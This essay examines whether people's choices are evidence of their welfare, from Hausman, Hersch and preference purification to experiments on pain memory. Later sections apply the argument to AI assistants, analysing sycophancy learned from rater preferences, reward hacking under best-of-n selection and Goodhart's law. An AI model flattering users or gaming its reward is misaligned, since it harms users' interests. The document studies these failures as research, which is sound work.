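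Life-satisfaction surveys rest on their own assumption, that people can competently evaluate how well their lives are going. Hersch thinks it is a platitude that they usually can, but there are exceptions. The economist Amartya Sen described destitute beggars and subjugated housewives who might judge that their lives were going well. In experiments that Hersch cites, people reported being happier with their lives as a whole after finding a dime on a photocopier, receiving a chocolate bar, or watching the German football team win. We can tell that those answers are unreliable because everyone knows that a dime hardly improves a life.

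Hausman wants economists to trust choices as evidence of welfare except where platitudes show that the conditions for doing so fail. If this method justifies relying on choices, it also justifies relying on life-satisfaction surveys, and on objective measures such as life expectancy where their assumptions hold. Hersch concludes that Hausman has argued for using any well-being measure whose assumptions hold, not for using preferences in particular.

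This would matter little if the measures always recommended the same policies. Hersch considers the reply that they usually do, and that the remaining disagreements may be slight or concern trivial policies. His main counterexample is the Easterlin paradox. In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer people within a country tend to be happier, but that the association is much weaker between countries and over time. Other economists have disputed the finding, and Easterlin and colleagues defended it in 2010. If it is correct, a government that judges policies by GDP per capita will give much more weight to economic growth than one that judges them by life satisfaction. Hersch also cites a study of colonoscopies in which patients' preferences did not match the total discomfort they had experienced.

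The Easterlin paradox may not be a disagreement between preferences and life satisfaction. Suppose people care partly about being richer than the people around them. If the neighbours' incomes stay the same, each person prefers a raise and is happier after getting one. If everybody gets a raise, nobody pulls ahead, and average happiness may barely change. None of these people has chosen between a country that grows and one that doesn't, so an economist would be wrong to infer what they prefer for the whole country from what each prefers for themselves.

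When measures disagree, that can be a reason to look more closely. The factory workers from the earlier example might choose four long shifts a week over five short ones, then report lower life satisfaction in a survey a year later. The economist can ask whether they had expected to be so tired. If they hadn't, their choice rested on a false belief, and the survey deserves more weight. They may instead have taken the long shifts for their parents' sake, in which case the choice was never good evidence of their own welfare. But if the researchers carried out the survey in the week the company announced redundancies, the economist should discount the survey.

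Hersch allows for this, since he agrees that policymakers should set aside a measure when its assumptions fail. His objection applies to the disagreements that remain. Ilse, one of the workers, spends her free day studying law. She enjoys her weeks less than before, as she expected, but wouldn't go back. Neither her choice nor her reports of her mood involves an obvious mistake. To say whether she is better off, we would have to know how to weigh a law degree against a year of tiredness. Platitudes about welfare don't settle that, and Hausman has committed himself to doing without a theory of welfare.

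According to Hersch, policymakers in this position can adopt a theory of well-being, choose a measure on purely pragmatic grounds, or give up trying to promote well-being through policy. He finds none of these appealing. Pragmatic reasons for using preferences are easy to find. Using them may, for example, show more respect for people's autonomy, and they may be easier to handle mathematically. But Hersch says these reasons don't show that preferences measure well-being better than the alternatives do.

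A less drastic reply is that the evidence about Ilse is mixed. This is not very helpful to a policymaker who has to decide soon, but Hausman claims only that preferences are evidence, and evidence from different sources often conflicts. Hersch's objection is more damaging to economists who consult only preferences, because the evidential account gives them no reason to ignore the surveys.

### Hausman's case against using happiness instead

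Hausman (2010) had already argued, in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, against proposals by several prominent economists that welfare economics should aim to make people happy instead of satisfying their preferences. He accepts that information about happiness is sometimes useful, but he thinks that "happiness" is too ambiguous, and the objections to identifying it with welfare too serious, for happiness to replace preference satisfaction as the measure. He also criticises the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's idea that welfare is "objective happiness", the sum of a person's momentary pleasures.

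The word "happiness" is indeed ambiguous. A man with a newborn baby may be tired and irritable for most of the day and still say that he has never been more satisfied with his life. He scores badly if we add up his feelings hour by hour, but well if we ask about his life as a whole. An economist who proposes to measure happiness has to say which of these to count. But Hausman's own work shows that "preference" has several meanings too, and he deals with that by choosing a definition. Defenders of happiness measures can do the same for "happiness".

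The objections to identifying welfare with happiness don't rule out happiness as evidence of welfare either. Nozick's experience machine suggests that a person can feel wonderful and still lack something that makes a life go well. This is a problem for the view that welfare *is* happiness, but Hersch needs only the weaker claim that happiness is evidence of welfare, and Nozick's case rarely, if ever, arises among the people economists survey. Hausman himself denies that welfare is preference satisfaction and still uses preferences as evidence, so he shouldn't reject happiness as evidence merely because it fails as a theory of welfare.

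A better argument for preferences is that they can reflect more than enjoyment. When Ilse decides to study law, she can weigh her enjoyment against everything else she thinks would be good for her, while Kahneman's measure, a sum of her momentary feelings, includes only the enjoyment. Unless hedonism is true, this is a serious drawback. The objection applies much less to life-satisfaction surveys, in which people are also asked to take everything into account. Surveys even have one advantage over choices, because Ilse has to predict what studying law will be like when she chooses it but can draw on experience when she later answers a survey.

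Hausman's argument works fairly well against using momentary pleasure as the only measure of welfare, but it doesn't answer Hersch. An economist could accept most of Hausman's argument and still want to ask Ilse, a year into her degree, how satisfied she is with her life.

### Correcting preferences for mistakes

People often choose differently depending on details that seem irrelevant, which casts doubt on the assumption, made so far in this dispute, that they have definite preferences. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a 1990 experiment with coffee mugs. The experimenters asked some students to choose between a mug and various amounts of money. They gave other students a mug and asked at which prices they would sell it. Every student would leave with either a mug or some money, so the two groups faced the same options.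 The median value of the mug was $3.12 for the students who were choosing and $7.12 for those who were selling. Being told that you already own a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. An economist who wants to know whether an apple or a chocolate bar would be better for these workers therefore gets different evidence depending on when they choose.

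Many behavioural economists respond by treating some of these choices as mistakes. They try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned properly, and use those corrected preferences to measure welfare. Hausman calls this preference purification and supports it in his 2012 book. He tells economists not to rely on preferences distorted by flaws such as overconfidence, inattention, bias towards the status quo or addiction, and thinks it sensible to "purify people's preferences of mistake and distortion" where they can. Purification matters to the evidential account because Hausman also accepts that people often fail to meet the account's conditions. If economists could correct these failures, they could use preferences as evidence of welfare much more widely.

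In some cases the correction is easy. Energy companies sometimes sell the same electricity under different and complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. Infante and colleagues agree that we can reasonably call this a mistake, since the customers presumably want to pay less and anyone can check which tariff costs less.

Other corrections rely on a theory of how people ought to choose. Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker consider a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who earlier gave inconsistent answers to questions about risky treatments. They assume that the patient ought to follow expected utility theory, which ranks each option by adding up the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They use the patient's answers to estimate how far the patient departs from this theory, for example by giving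 losses extra weight. They then remove the estimated departures, and the doctor chooses the treatment that the corrected preferences favour.

Switching from preferences to happiness wouldn't avoid the problem of inconsistency. Infante and colleagues point out that people's judgments of their own happiness also depend on what they happen to be thinking about when asked.

### Whether people have an inner rational agent

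Infante and colleagues argue that preference purification assumes each person contains a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Purification then means trying to find out what this agent wants. They think psychology gives us no reason to believe such an agent exists. Psychologists must explain good reasoning as much as mistakes, so economists can't assume that consistent preferences are what remains once we take the psychology away.

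To illustrate this, they imagine a man called Joe who, like Erik in his canteen, takes cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who shares Joe's tastes and feelings but has perfect information, unlimited intelligence and complete self-control. If Joe's choices depend on the display only because he reasons badly, SuperReasoner should choose the same item however the food is displayed.

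Infante and colleagues see no reason why SuperReasoner should choose the same food however it is displayed. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much the fruit would benefit his health, but this knowledge may not settle which is better overall. Like Joe, he feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of good reasoning if he takes it. There would then be no hidden preference for the cafeteria's manager to discover. Hausman doesn't think that sound reasoning must rank every pair of options, so he can't assume that a person whose choices depend on the display has made a mistake.

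The statistician Leonard Savage once tried to purify his own preferences, and the result supports Infante and colleagues. He considered four gambles devised by the economist Maurice Allais, which can be written as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
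| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Like many people, Savage at first preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. But gambles 1 and 2 pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do gambles 3 and 4. On the first 11 tickets, gamble 3 pays the same as gamble 1, and gamble 4 pays the same as gamble 2. According to expected utility theory, which Savage accepted, anyone who prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 should therefore prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4.

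Savage asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He decided he wouldn't, reversed one of his two earlier choices to make them consistent, and said he had corrected an error. But he could also have made them consistent by reversing the other. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that his reflections led him to the one correct answer. And if Savage had to make up his mind by reflecting in this way, it is hard to believe that an economist could have found the answer in his earlier choices.

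### Hausman's reply and structural rationality

Hausman replied in 2016 that purification doesn't require an inner rational agent. His example, described in Beck's *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (2022), is a woman who cares about her health but sometimes goes on sugar binges and immediately regrets them. Hausman thinks it is fairly uncontroversial that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational. We can infer this from her regret, her concern for her health and the common knowledge that sugar binges are unhealthy, without supposing that there is a rational agent inside her.

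Infante and colleagues answered with counterexamples and insisted that Hausman's case makes sense only if there is an inner rational agent. Beck thinks the debate stalled here because nobody on Hausman's side had explained what purified preferences are, if not the preferences of such an agent.

Beck offers an explanation based on structural rationality, which he takes mainly from the philosopher John Broome. A person is structurally rational if their attitudes fit together, however they came to have them. For example, you are irrational if you intend to buy an apple, believe that this requires going to the market, and believe that it is up to you whether you go, but don't intend to go. This is true even if no faulty process produced the mismatch. On Beck's account, someone's purified preferences are the ones they would have if they were structurally rational and their attitudes otherwise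 stayed as close as possible to their actual ones.

The woman in Hausman's example intends to stay healthy and believes that this requires choosing fruit and that the choice is up to her, yet she intends to eat cake. Her attitudes would be consistent if she intended to eat fruit instead. A friend could point this out to her without either of them having to believe in an inner rational agent.

However, she could also become consistent by ceasing to care about her health or by coming to believe that cake is harmless. At first sight, each change also affects just one attitude. Beck says that the smallest overall change should count, but he relies on an intuitive sense of which changes are small. That intuition seems right here, because if she stopped caring about her health, her regret would no longer make sense, and presumably neither would many of her other habits and plans.

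The account is harder to apply to the coffee mugs. A student who would sell a mug for no less than $7 but would pick $4 over a mug can become consistent by lowering the selling price or by raising the minimum they would take instead of a mug. Neither result seems closer to what the student already thinks. Beck recognises this as a general problem for his account, since several consistent sets of attitudes may be equally close to a person's actual ones.

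He also asks why preferences that someone merely *would* have should tell us anything about their actual welfare. He thinks defenders of purification should answer by adopting the evidential account, and the two fit together well. If welfare consisted in satisfying preferences, it would be odd for people to benefit from satisfying preferences they don't have. But if preferences are only evidence, a purified preference can be more like a corrected measurement. Someone who knows their bathroom scales read two kilos too high can subtract the excess, and it doesn't matter that the scales never displayed the corrected number.

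But to correct preference data, we have to know which way they are wrong. We do know this in the sugar binge example, because illness is obviously bad for people. The purified preference for fruit is therefore good evidence, though much of its evidential value comes from what we already knew about health. We have no such obvious truth to guide us in the mug example. Consistent attitudes can also rest on false beliefs. A smoker who is convinced that cigarettes are harmless may have perfectly consistent attitudes and still be wrong about what is good for him.

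Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest use of purification. Economists and doctors sometimes have to tidy up inconsistent data before using them in a model, and they can do so without claiming to have discovered what anyone really wants. A doctor with an unconscious patient, for example, still has to make a decision. Beck objects that this imposes the planner's standards on people and makes the results much weaker as evidence of their welfare. This seems right, but it is a reason to be modest about the results, not to believe in hidden preferences. When choices depend on irrelevant details and nothing shows which choice is mistaken, an economist can report the range, as with Erik's lunches. The two median values for the mug are decent evidence that a typical student would be better off with the mug than with 50 cents, but they don't help decide between the mug and $5.

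### Deferring to people's own conceptions of well-being

Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius (2015), in *Well-Being Policy: What Standard of Well-Being?*, give a different reason to listen to people. They defend pragmatic subjectivism, the view that governments that want to promote well-being should generally defer to people's own conceptions of it. They assume that some policies to promote well-being are legitimate, and they base the case for deference on widely accepted principles of respect for persons, so it doesn't require that well-being is whatever people think it is. Citizens disagree about what makes a life go well, and a government that imposed its own answer would fail to respect them.

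Deferring to people's own conceptions of well-being gives the government a principled way to choose between measures when they conflict, which Hersch couldn't find in the evidential account. Ilse thinks achievement matters more to her life than comfort, so a government that defers to her should give more weight to her choice to study law than to her reports of tiredness. If her colleague thinks a good life is above all a pleasant one, the government should pay more attention to how he feels from day to day. A government can defer to people's conceptions without deferring to every choice they make. When a smoker who thinks health is central to her well-being buys cigarettes, the purchase goes against the conception the government is supposed to respect.

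The argument from respect for persons does not make people's preferences better evidence of their welfare. Suppose a town's residents believe they would be better off living further apart, with large gardens and long drives to work, but the council has excellent evidence that people who move to such places end up lonelier and in worse health. On the evidential account, the council should now trust the residents' preference less as a sign of what is good for them. On the argument from respect, the council should tell the residents what it has learned, but if they still hold to their conception of a good life, it has much the same reason to respect that conception as before.

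Having better evidence about people's welfare also doesn't give anyone the right to decide for them. A panel of psychologists might predict better than the residents which kind of neighbourhood would suit them, but the panel would have no right to decide where anybody lives. And if Ilse is wrong about how much a law degree adds to her life, a government that defers to her will have treated her properly but may still have left her worse off.

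## How much a preference can tell us about welfare

Hausman and McPherson conclude only that the option a good judge prefers is "probably" better for that person. That probability depends partly on how likely the option was to be better before anyone chose, and also on how much more often people choose such an option when it is better for them than when it is worse. Statisticians express that comparison as a likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

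Suppose Karin is choosing between two answers from an assistant, A and B, and nothing suggests beforehand which would be better for her. (The numbers for Karin and the other imaginary people here are invented.) If she picks the better answer 80% of the time, she picks A with probability 0.8 when A is better and 0.2 when B is better, so her choice of A has a likelihood ratio of 4. By Bayes's theorem, we multiply the starting odds by this ratio, so even odds become 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that A is better for her.

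If Karin picks the better answer only half the time, the ratio is 1 and her choice isn't evidence either way. If she picks it 40% of the time, the ratio is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and A's chance of being better falls to 40%, so her choice of A is evidence against A. This can happen simply because the worse answers are usually more pleasant to read.

We also have to consider how likely an answer was to be better for someone before she chose it. Suppose answer A tells Karin to stop taking a medicine her doctor prescribed, and we think A has a 10% chance of being better for her than B. If she picks the better answer 80% of the time, her choosing A raises that chance to about 31% (the odds go from 1:9 to 4:9), so A is still probably worse.

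A single reliability figure can also hide that some choices are better evidence than others. Suppose people who ask an assistant about a quarrel pick the flattering answer 90% of the time when it is better for them, and 70% of the time when the useful answer is better. If each answer is equally likely to be better, they pick the better one 60% of the time. But when someone picks the flattering answer, the likelihood ratio in its favour is only 0.9/0.7, so the chance that it was better is 56%. When someone picks the useful answer, the ratio in its favour is 0.3/0.1, and the chance is 75%. Picking the less tempting answer is better evidence because few people do it by mistake.

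Whether users meet Hausman's conditions also affects the ratio. Suppose half of an assistant's users meet the conditions and pick the better answer 90% of the time, while the other half don't and pick it 40% of the time. Overall, users pick the better answer 65% of the time, so for a developer who can't tell the two groups apart, each choice has a ratio of about 1.9. If the developer could identify the users who meet the conditions, perhaps by asking a few questions about what they had understood, each of those users' choices would have a ratio of 9.

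Probabilities also help set the threshold that Hausman and McPherson did not specify. If the harm from acting on a mistaken preference would be nine times the benefit from acting on a sound one, the threshold should be a 90% probability that the preference is sound.

### When raters share a mistake

Developers usually collect judgments from many people, which helps a great deal if the people make different mistakes. Suppose 100 raters compare the flattering answer with the useful one. Each has a 60% chance of picking the better answer, and one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Each vote then multiplies the odds that the chosen answer is better by 1.5. If 60 raters pick the flattering answer and 40 the useful one, the 20 extra votes give a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,300, in favor of the flattering answer. This is very strong evidence, even though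 each rater is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that flattery sways the raters on questions like this, so that each has a 60% chance of picking the flattering answer whichever answer is better. Let q be the probability of a 60–40 vote for the flattering answer if that answer is better. If the useful answer is better, flattery could still produce the same vote, with probability 0.2 × q. The chance that flattery had no effect and an unusual number of raters made mistakes adds almost nothing. The likelihood ratio is therefore about q/(0.2 × q), or 5.

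The ratio would still be 5 if 6,000 of 10,000 raters had picked the flattering answer. A ratio of 5 raises a probability of 50% to 83%, and more votes don't change that, because they only give a more precise estimate of how many raters prefer flattery. A reward model trained on the votes with the Bradley-Terry formula has the same limitation. To learn more, the developer needs evidence that isn't influenced by flattery in the same way, such as whether the friends had made up a month later.

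Raters' preference for validation seems to vary between datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares three. People often preferred the more validating answer in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers, and in HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. In Community Alignment, where people compared four answers at a time, they often preferred the less validating one. The preferred answers in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF were only slightly more likely than the rejected ones to contain *inappropriate* agreement.

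A developer can notice a leaning in one group of raters by comparing it with groups that don't share it, which is mildly encouraging. But a model may learn the wrong thing even from raters who judge correctly. If most users' claims are true, raters will rightly favour answers that agree with those claims, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* points out that a model may then learn to associate agreement in general with reward.

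### Picking the most preferred of many outputs

Developers also use preferences to pick the best of many outputs. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to a request, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. This favours good answers, but also answers that the reward model overrates.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose an output's preference score is P = W + F, where W is its real benefit to the user and F is its flattery. The user's welfare is U = W − 0.5F, so each unit of flattery raises the score by one unit and lowers welfare by half a unit. W and F are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

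The covariance of P and U is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and their variances are 2 and 1.25, so their correlation is 0.5/√(2 × 1.25), or about 0.32. We can expect a quarter of a unit of welfare (U) for every unit of an output's score (P), which is the covariance divided by the variance of P.

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winning output therefore scores about 2.51 × √2 = 3.55 on average, and its expected welfare is a quarter of that, or 0.89. If the developer could select on U directly, the winner's expected welfare would be about 2.80.

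| Number of outputs | Winner's score (P) | Winner's flattery (F) | Winner's welfare (U) | Welfare if U could be seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.54 | 1.72 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.89 | 2.80 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.15 | 3.62 |

Half of the winner's score comes from flattery, and the developer gets only about a third of the available welfare. But the user is still better off with the winner than with a random output, and choosing the winner from more outputs helps them further.

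Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a general result of this kind about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. If a goal and an error are jointly normal, the expected goal can keep rising with the measure even when the goal and error are dependent, as they are here. Their formula gives the same quarter of a unit. They state it for goals that vary more than the error, which isn't true in this example, but it only needs P and U to be positively correlated. They also show that among the very highest scores, the correlation between measure and goal shrinks to zero. A developer can therefore use preferences to find a good group of outputs, but the scores are little help in picking the best output in that group.

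Even with normal distributions, selection helps only if the covariance is positive. In this example, the covariance is the variance of W minus half the variance of F. If the outputs varied more in flattery, so that F had a variance of 3, the covariance would be 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Picking the highest score would then make users worse off than picking at random, even with only two outputs. So a developer also needs to know how much the outputs differ in flattery and in benefit.

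An imperfect score needn't lead to harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every output, so the best output still scores highest. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four ways true quality can change as n, the number of outputs sampled, grows: it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

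### When stronger selection does harm

If benefit and flattery are both normally distributed, a very high score usually combines a lot of each, because extreme values of either are rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of wealth, single values can be enormous. If flattery were heavy-tailed and benefit weren't, the highest scores would nearly always be due to flattery alone.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers scores that equal the true value plus an independent error. It proves that if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, then as we accept only higher and higher scores, the expected true value of the outputs we accept falls back to the average for all outputs. If the error's tail is thin enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead rises without limit.

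The heavy-tailed case is worse if flattery harms people. Welfare is then W − 0.5F, where W is the true benefit and F is the error from flattery. At very high scores, the expected benefit returns to 0 while flattery keeps growing, so expected welfare falls without limit.

Changing the distribution of flattery in the example shows the danger. Suppose 1% of outputs have a flattery of 9.9 (perhaps they tell the user that they are a genius whom nobody else understands) and the rest have −0.1. The mean of F is still 0, its variance is still about 1, and the correlation between preference and welfare is still 0.32. With 10 outputs to choose from, the winner's expected welfare is about 0.97, which is better than in the normal case. With 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one output is extremely flattering. That output will almost certainly win, and expected welfare drops to about −2.0. A developer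 who had measured the correlation and tested the system with 10 outputs would not have noticed the problem.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind of failure extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leads outside the range where the measure and the goal were correlated, often with little warning. It distinguishes this from regressional Goodhart, the milder shortfall we should expect whenever a measure and a goal are imperfectly correlated.

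El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find that selection can also become useless without becoming harmful. They consider a goal that varies evenly between 0 and 1. With an exponentially distributed error, stronger selection improves the goal up to a point and then makes no difference. With a heavier-tailed power-law error, the goal improves and then falls back to its starting level. Their calculations suggest that for power-law errors, even a correlation of 0.99 may not justify keeping fewer than the top 14% of options.

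They also construct a case in which selection does unlimited damage even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. In this case, worse options have heavier-tailed errors, so strong selection favours terrible options that happen to have enormous errors. An assistant might behave like this if its worst answers usually got poor ratings but occasionally got extremely high ones.

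Flattery can do harm even without heavy tails if its harm grows faster than its appeal. If W and F are again normally distributed but welfare is U = W − 0.5F², mild flattery does very little damage and extreme flattery does a lot. (So does extreme rudeness, since F² is also large when F is very negative.) Expected welfare rises from −0.5 for a random output to 0.16 for the best of 10 by preference, then falls to about −0.1 for the best of 100 and −0.62 for the best of 1,000, which is worse than choosing at random.

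It is hard to say which of these cases is closest to real assistants. Kwa and colleagues used an openly available reward model to score 16,000 pieces of text written by one language model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, which is some evidence against heavy-tailed errors in that reward model. But Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimizing against small reward models could lower true performance, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened because the reward models' errors depended on the true value.

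They illustrate such dependence with an example in which quality is normally distributed with variance 1. Outputs with a quality between −1 and 1 get scores with a random error of variance 4, while all the others get exactly the score they deserve. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling outputs that were lucky, so even the strongest selection yields an expected quality of only 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but outputs near the top of the middling range need less luck to reach a high score, so the limit is 1.)

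The distribution of scores also can't show whether harm grows faster than appeal, because the scores don't measure harm. A developer has to examine the outputs that are selected. Best-of-n sampling gives the user the highest-scoring of n outputs, so an output's chance of being selected is proportional to p^(n − 1), where p is its percentile as a fraction. With n = 100, an output at the 99th percentile is about 37 times as likely to reach the user as it would be without selection, while an average output almost never does. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that best-of-n amplifies undesirable answers if they are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones. Checking whether the top 1% of outputs are good for users is therefore more informative than measuring the correlation between score and welfare across all outputs.

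### Counting only choices that don't conflict

Another way to guard against error is to rely only on choices that people make consistently. Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which left Erik's cake and fruit unranked, requires choices to be consistent across all settings, including different times of day.

Suppose Karin asks an assistant about 20 quarrels. She picks the candid answer in 19 of them and the flattering one once, late at night. Under the rule, we can't rank candour above flattery for her unless that one choice was a demonstrable mistake, which is very cautious. If we treated the 20 choices as independent and assumed that she is right 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio for candour would be 4^18, or about 69 billion. That figure is absurd because Karin brings much the same habits and blind spots to every quarrel, but 19 choices out of 20 are surely some evidence that candour is better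 for her.

If Karin had picked flattery all 20 times, the rule would rank it above candour. But she would have made the same choices if flattery always tempted her, whether or not it was good for her. The rule helps only with errors that vary with the setting, such as Karin's late-night choice. Studying more settings can reveal more conflicts, but we then have to decide which settings should count. If we discount her late-night choices because she was tired, we are already relying on a view about when she judges well.

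This might not trouble Douglas Bernheim, because he doesn't claim to measure well-being. He defines welfare directly in terms of choice in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2008). He suggests that choices may deserve deference because they are good proxies for well-being, because deferring to them leads to better government, or because choice matters in itself. Only the first reason would make choices evidence in Hausman's sense, and Bernheim argues that choices alone can't establish that they are good proxies.

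In one of his examples, a person's well-being depends on how much they enjoy what they get and on the guilt they feel if they could have chosen something more virtuous. Suppose Jonas feels so guilty about unhealthy food that he always picks the healthiest dish. When his canteen has salad, soup and cake, he takes the salad and feels no guilt, but he doesn't enjoy it much. If the canteen had only cake, he would enjoy his meal far more, and he still wouldn't feel guilty because there would be nothing healthier to choose.

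Jonas always chooses salad over cake, but his choices show only what he considers virtuous. He would pick the salad whether he loved cake or hated it, so his choice has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of how much he would enjoy either. Letting him choose between canteens wouldn't help, because he would also feel guilty about going to the one that serves only cake.

The example depends on guilt outweighing everything else. A person who felt less guilt would sometimes take the cake, and those choices would show something about what they enjoy. An economist who can use evidence other than choices could also ask Jonas how he liked his lunch on the day the kitchen ran out of everything else. So Bernheim's argument is a good reason to combine choices with other evidence, but it doesn't show that choices are useless.

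When choices conflict, we can sometimes tell which one is better evidence of welfare. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models people who use an online platform as having an impulsive system 1, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a forward-looking system 2, which decides whether to visit the platform at all. People may stay longer because they are getting more of what system 2 values, or because system 1 is making more of the decisions. In this model, a decision to open the app in the morning is better evidence of welfare than another hour spent scrolling at night. A platform that wanted to benefit its users could still harm them if it assumed that they wanted everything they watched.

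### Preferences changed by the option itself

Using something can change how much a person wants it, as might happen when someone talks to an AI companion every evening. The discussion so far has assumed that preferences stay the same.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommendation algorithm with this effect. A user has an intrinsic taste θ, which is a number, and the algorithm recommends items that are also numbers. After t items, the taste that the user reports is:

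(α × θ + the sum of the items so far) / (α + t)

The larger α is, the less the items change the user's reported taste. Suppose the user's intrinsic taste θ is 0.2, α is 5, and the algorithm always recommends items at 1. After 5 items, the user reports a taste of 0.6, and after 100 items, 0.96. By then, intrinsic taste accounts for less than 5% of the reported taste, and the rest reflects what the algorithm has shown the user.

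In the simulation, the user says after each item whether they want higher or lower numbers, and the algorithm adjusts the next one. The designers want to find the best size for these adjustments, but they assume α is 50 when it is really 5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang tried 100,000 settings and found a correlation of 0.8 between the satisfaction the designers would predict and the satisfaction users would get. But the setting with the highest predicted score, 61,099, had an actual score of only 986. The best setting would have scored 56,539.

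They call this a very simplified example, and it probably understates the problem. Their formula measures satisfaction by how close each item is to the user's changed taste, so an algorithm could score well by changing what people want and then supplying it. A high score would not show that users were better off for having the new taste.

We can express the effect of such changes as a likelihood ratio. Suppose that before trying an AI companion, 60% of the people who would benefit from it want one, compared with 40% of the people it would harm. Those who would benefit are then 1.5 times as likely to want one, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5. After a month of use, 90% of those who benefit want to keep it, but so do 80% of those it harms, because they have got used to it. The ratio falls to about 1.1. More people want the companion than before, but wanting it is weaker evidence that it is good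 for them.

Wanting to stop, however, is more informative. Of those who are harmed, 20% want to stop, compared with 10% of those who benefit, a ratio of 2 in favour of harm. The habit makes people want to continue, so those who want to give up the companion anyway probably have another reason.

Experience can also make people better judges, since someone who has used a companion for a month knows more about it than someone who has only read the advert. If only 30% of the people it harmed wanted to keep it after a month, the ratio would be 3, and users' preferences would be better evidence than before. Whether a trial period makes preferences more or less informative therefore depends on whether people mostly learn from it or mostly get used to the product.

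A developer can partly separate the effect of familiarity from other reasons for a preference by randomly assigning people to one of two assistants for a month, then asking everyone which they would rather keep. If each group prefers the assistant it had, familiarity may explain both results. If most people in both groups prefer assistant A, those who used B can't be preferring A out of habit. That is better evidence for A, but it isn't conclusive, because people who have barely used A may just find its flattery appealing.

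Changing preferences are a deeper problem for the constitutive view. Suppose a city replaces parking spaces with cycle lanes. Most residents oppose the change at first, but after two years of cycling to work, most would object to bringing the parking spaces back. If welfare consists in satisfying preferences, we need to know whether the old or the new preferences count, and the policy has changed the standard by which we judge it. On the evidential account, the residents' preferences at both times are evidence about whether their lives go better with the lanes. The earlier preferences may rest on false beliefs about cycling and the later ones on habit. An economist can check for both, for example by surveying people who recently moved to the city from places with and without cycle lanes.

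## Experiments that compare people's choices with their well-being

To find out how often people choose what is good for them, researchers have to record people's preferences and measure their well-being independently of their choices. Psychologists and economists have done this with hospital patients, students and social media users. Choices and well-being measures often agree, but when they don't, it can be hard to say why.

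The factory workers who chose long shifts and later reported lower life satisfaction may have made a mistake or wanted something other than their own happiness, or the survey may have measured their well-being badly. These are the three main explanations for why people's choices don't always match their reported well-being.

Higher satisfaction wouldn't have shown that they chose well either, because they might have been more satisfied still with short shifts.

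### Memories of pain

In 1996 Kahneman and the physician Donald Redelmeier published a study of 154 people having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The patients reported their pain every minute during the procedure and rated the total pain afterwards. These ratings were barely related to the length of the procedure, even though some procedures took 4 minutes and others more than an hour. Hersch gives the correlation as 0.03. The ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of the pain at the worst moment and the pain in the last three minutes, a pattern that Kahneman called the peak-end rule.

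For example, suppose Mina has a procedure that causes ten minutes of pain at level 6. Nils has the same ten minutes, followed by five more at level 2. Multiplying the pain level by the minutes gives a total of 60 for Mina and 70 for Nils. But the average of the worst pain and the final pain is 6 for Mina and only 4 for Nils, so Nils will probably remember his procedure as milder, although he suffered more pain in total.

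*When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman et al., 1993) describes an experiment in which people chose between two painful experiences, whereas the colonoscopy patients only rated their memories. In one trial, participants held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In the other, they did the same with the other hand but kept it in for another 30 seconds while the experimenters warmed the water to 15°C, which still hurt, though less. When the experimenters later asked which trial they would rather repeat, most picked the longer one.

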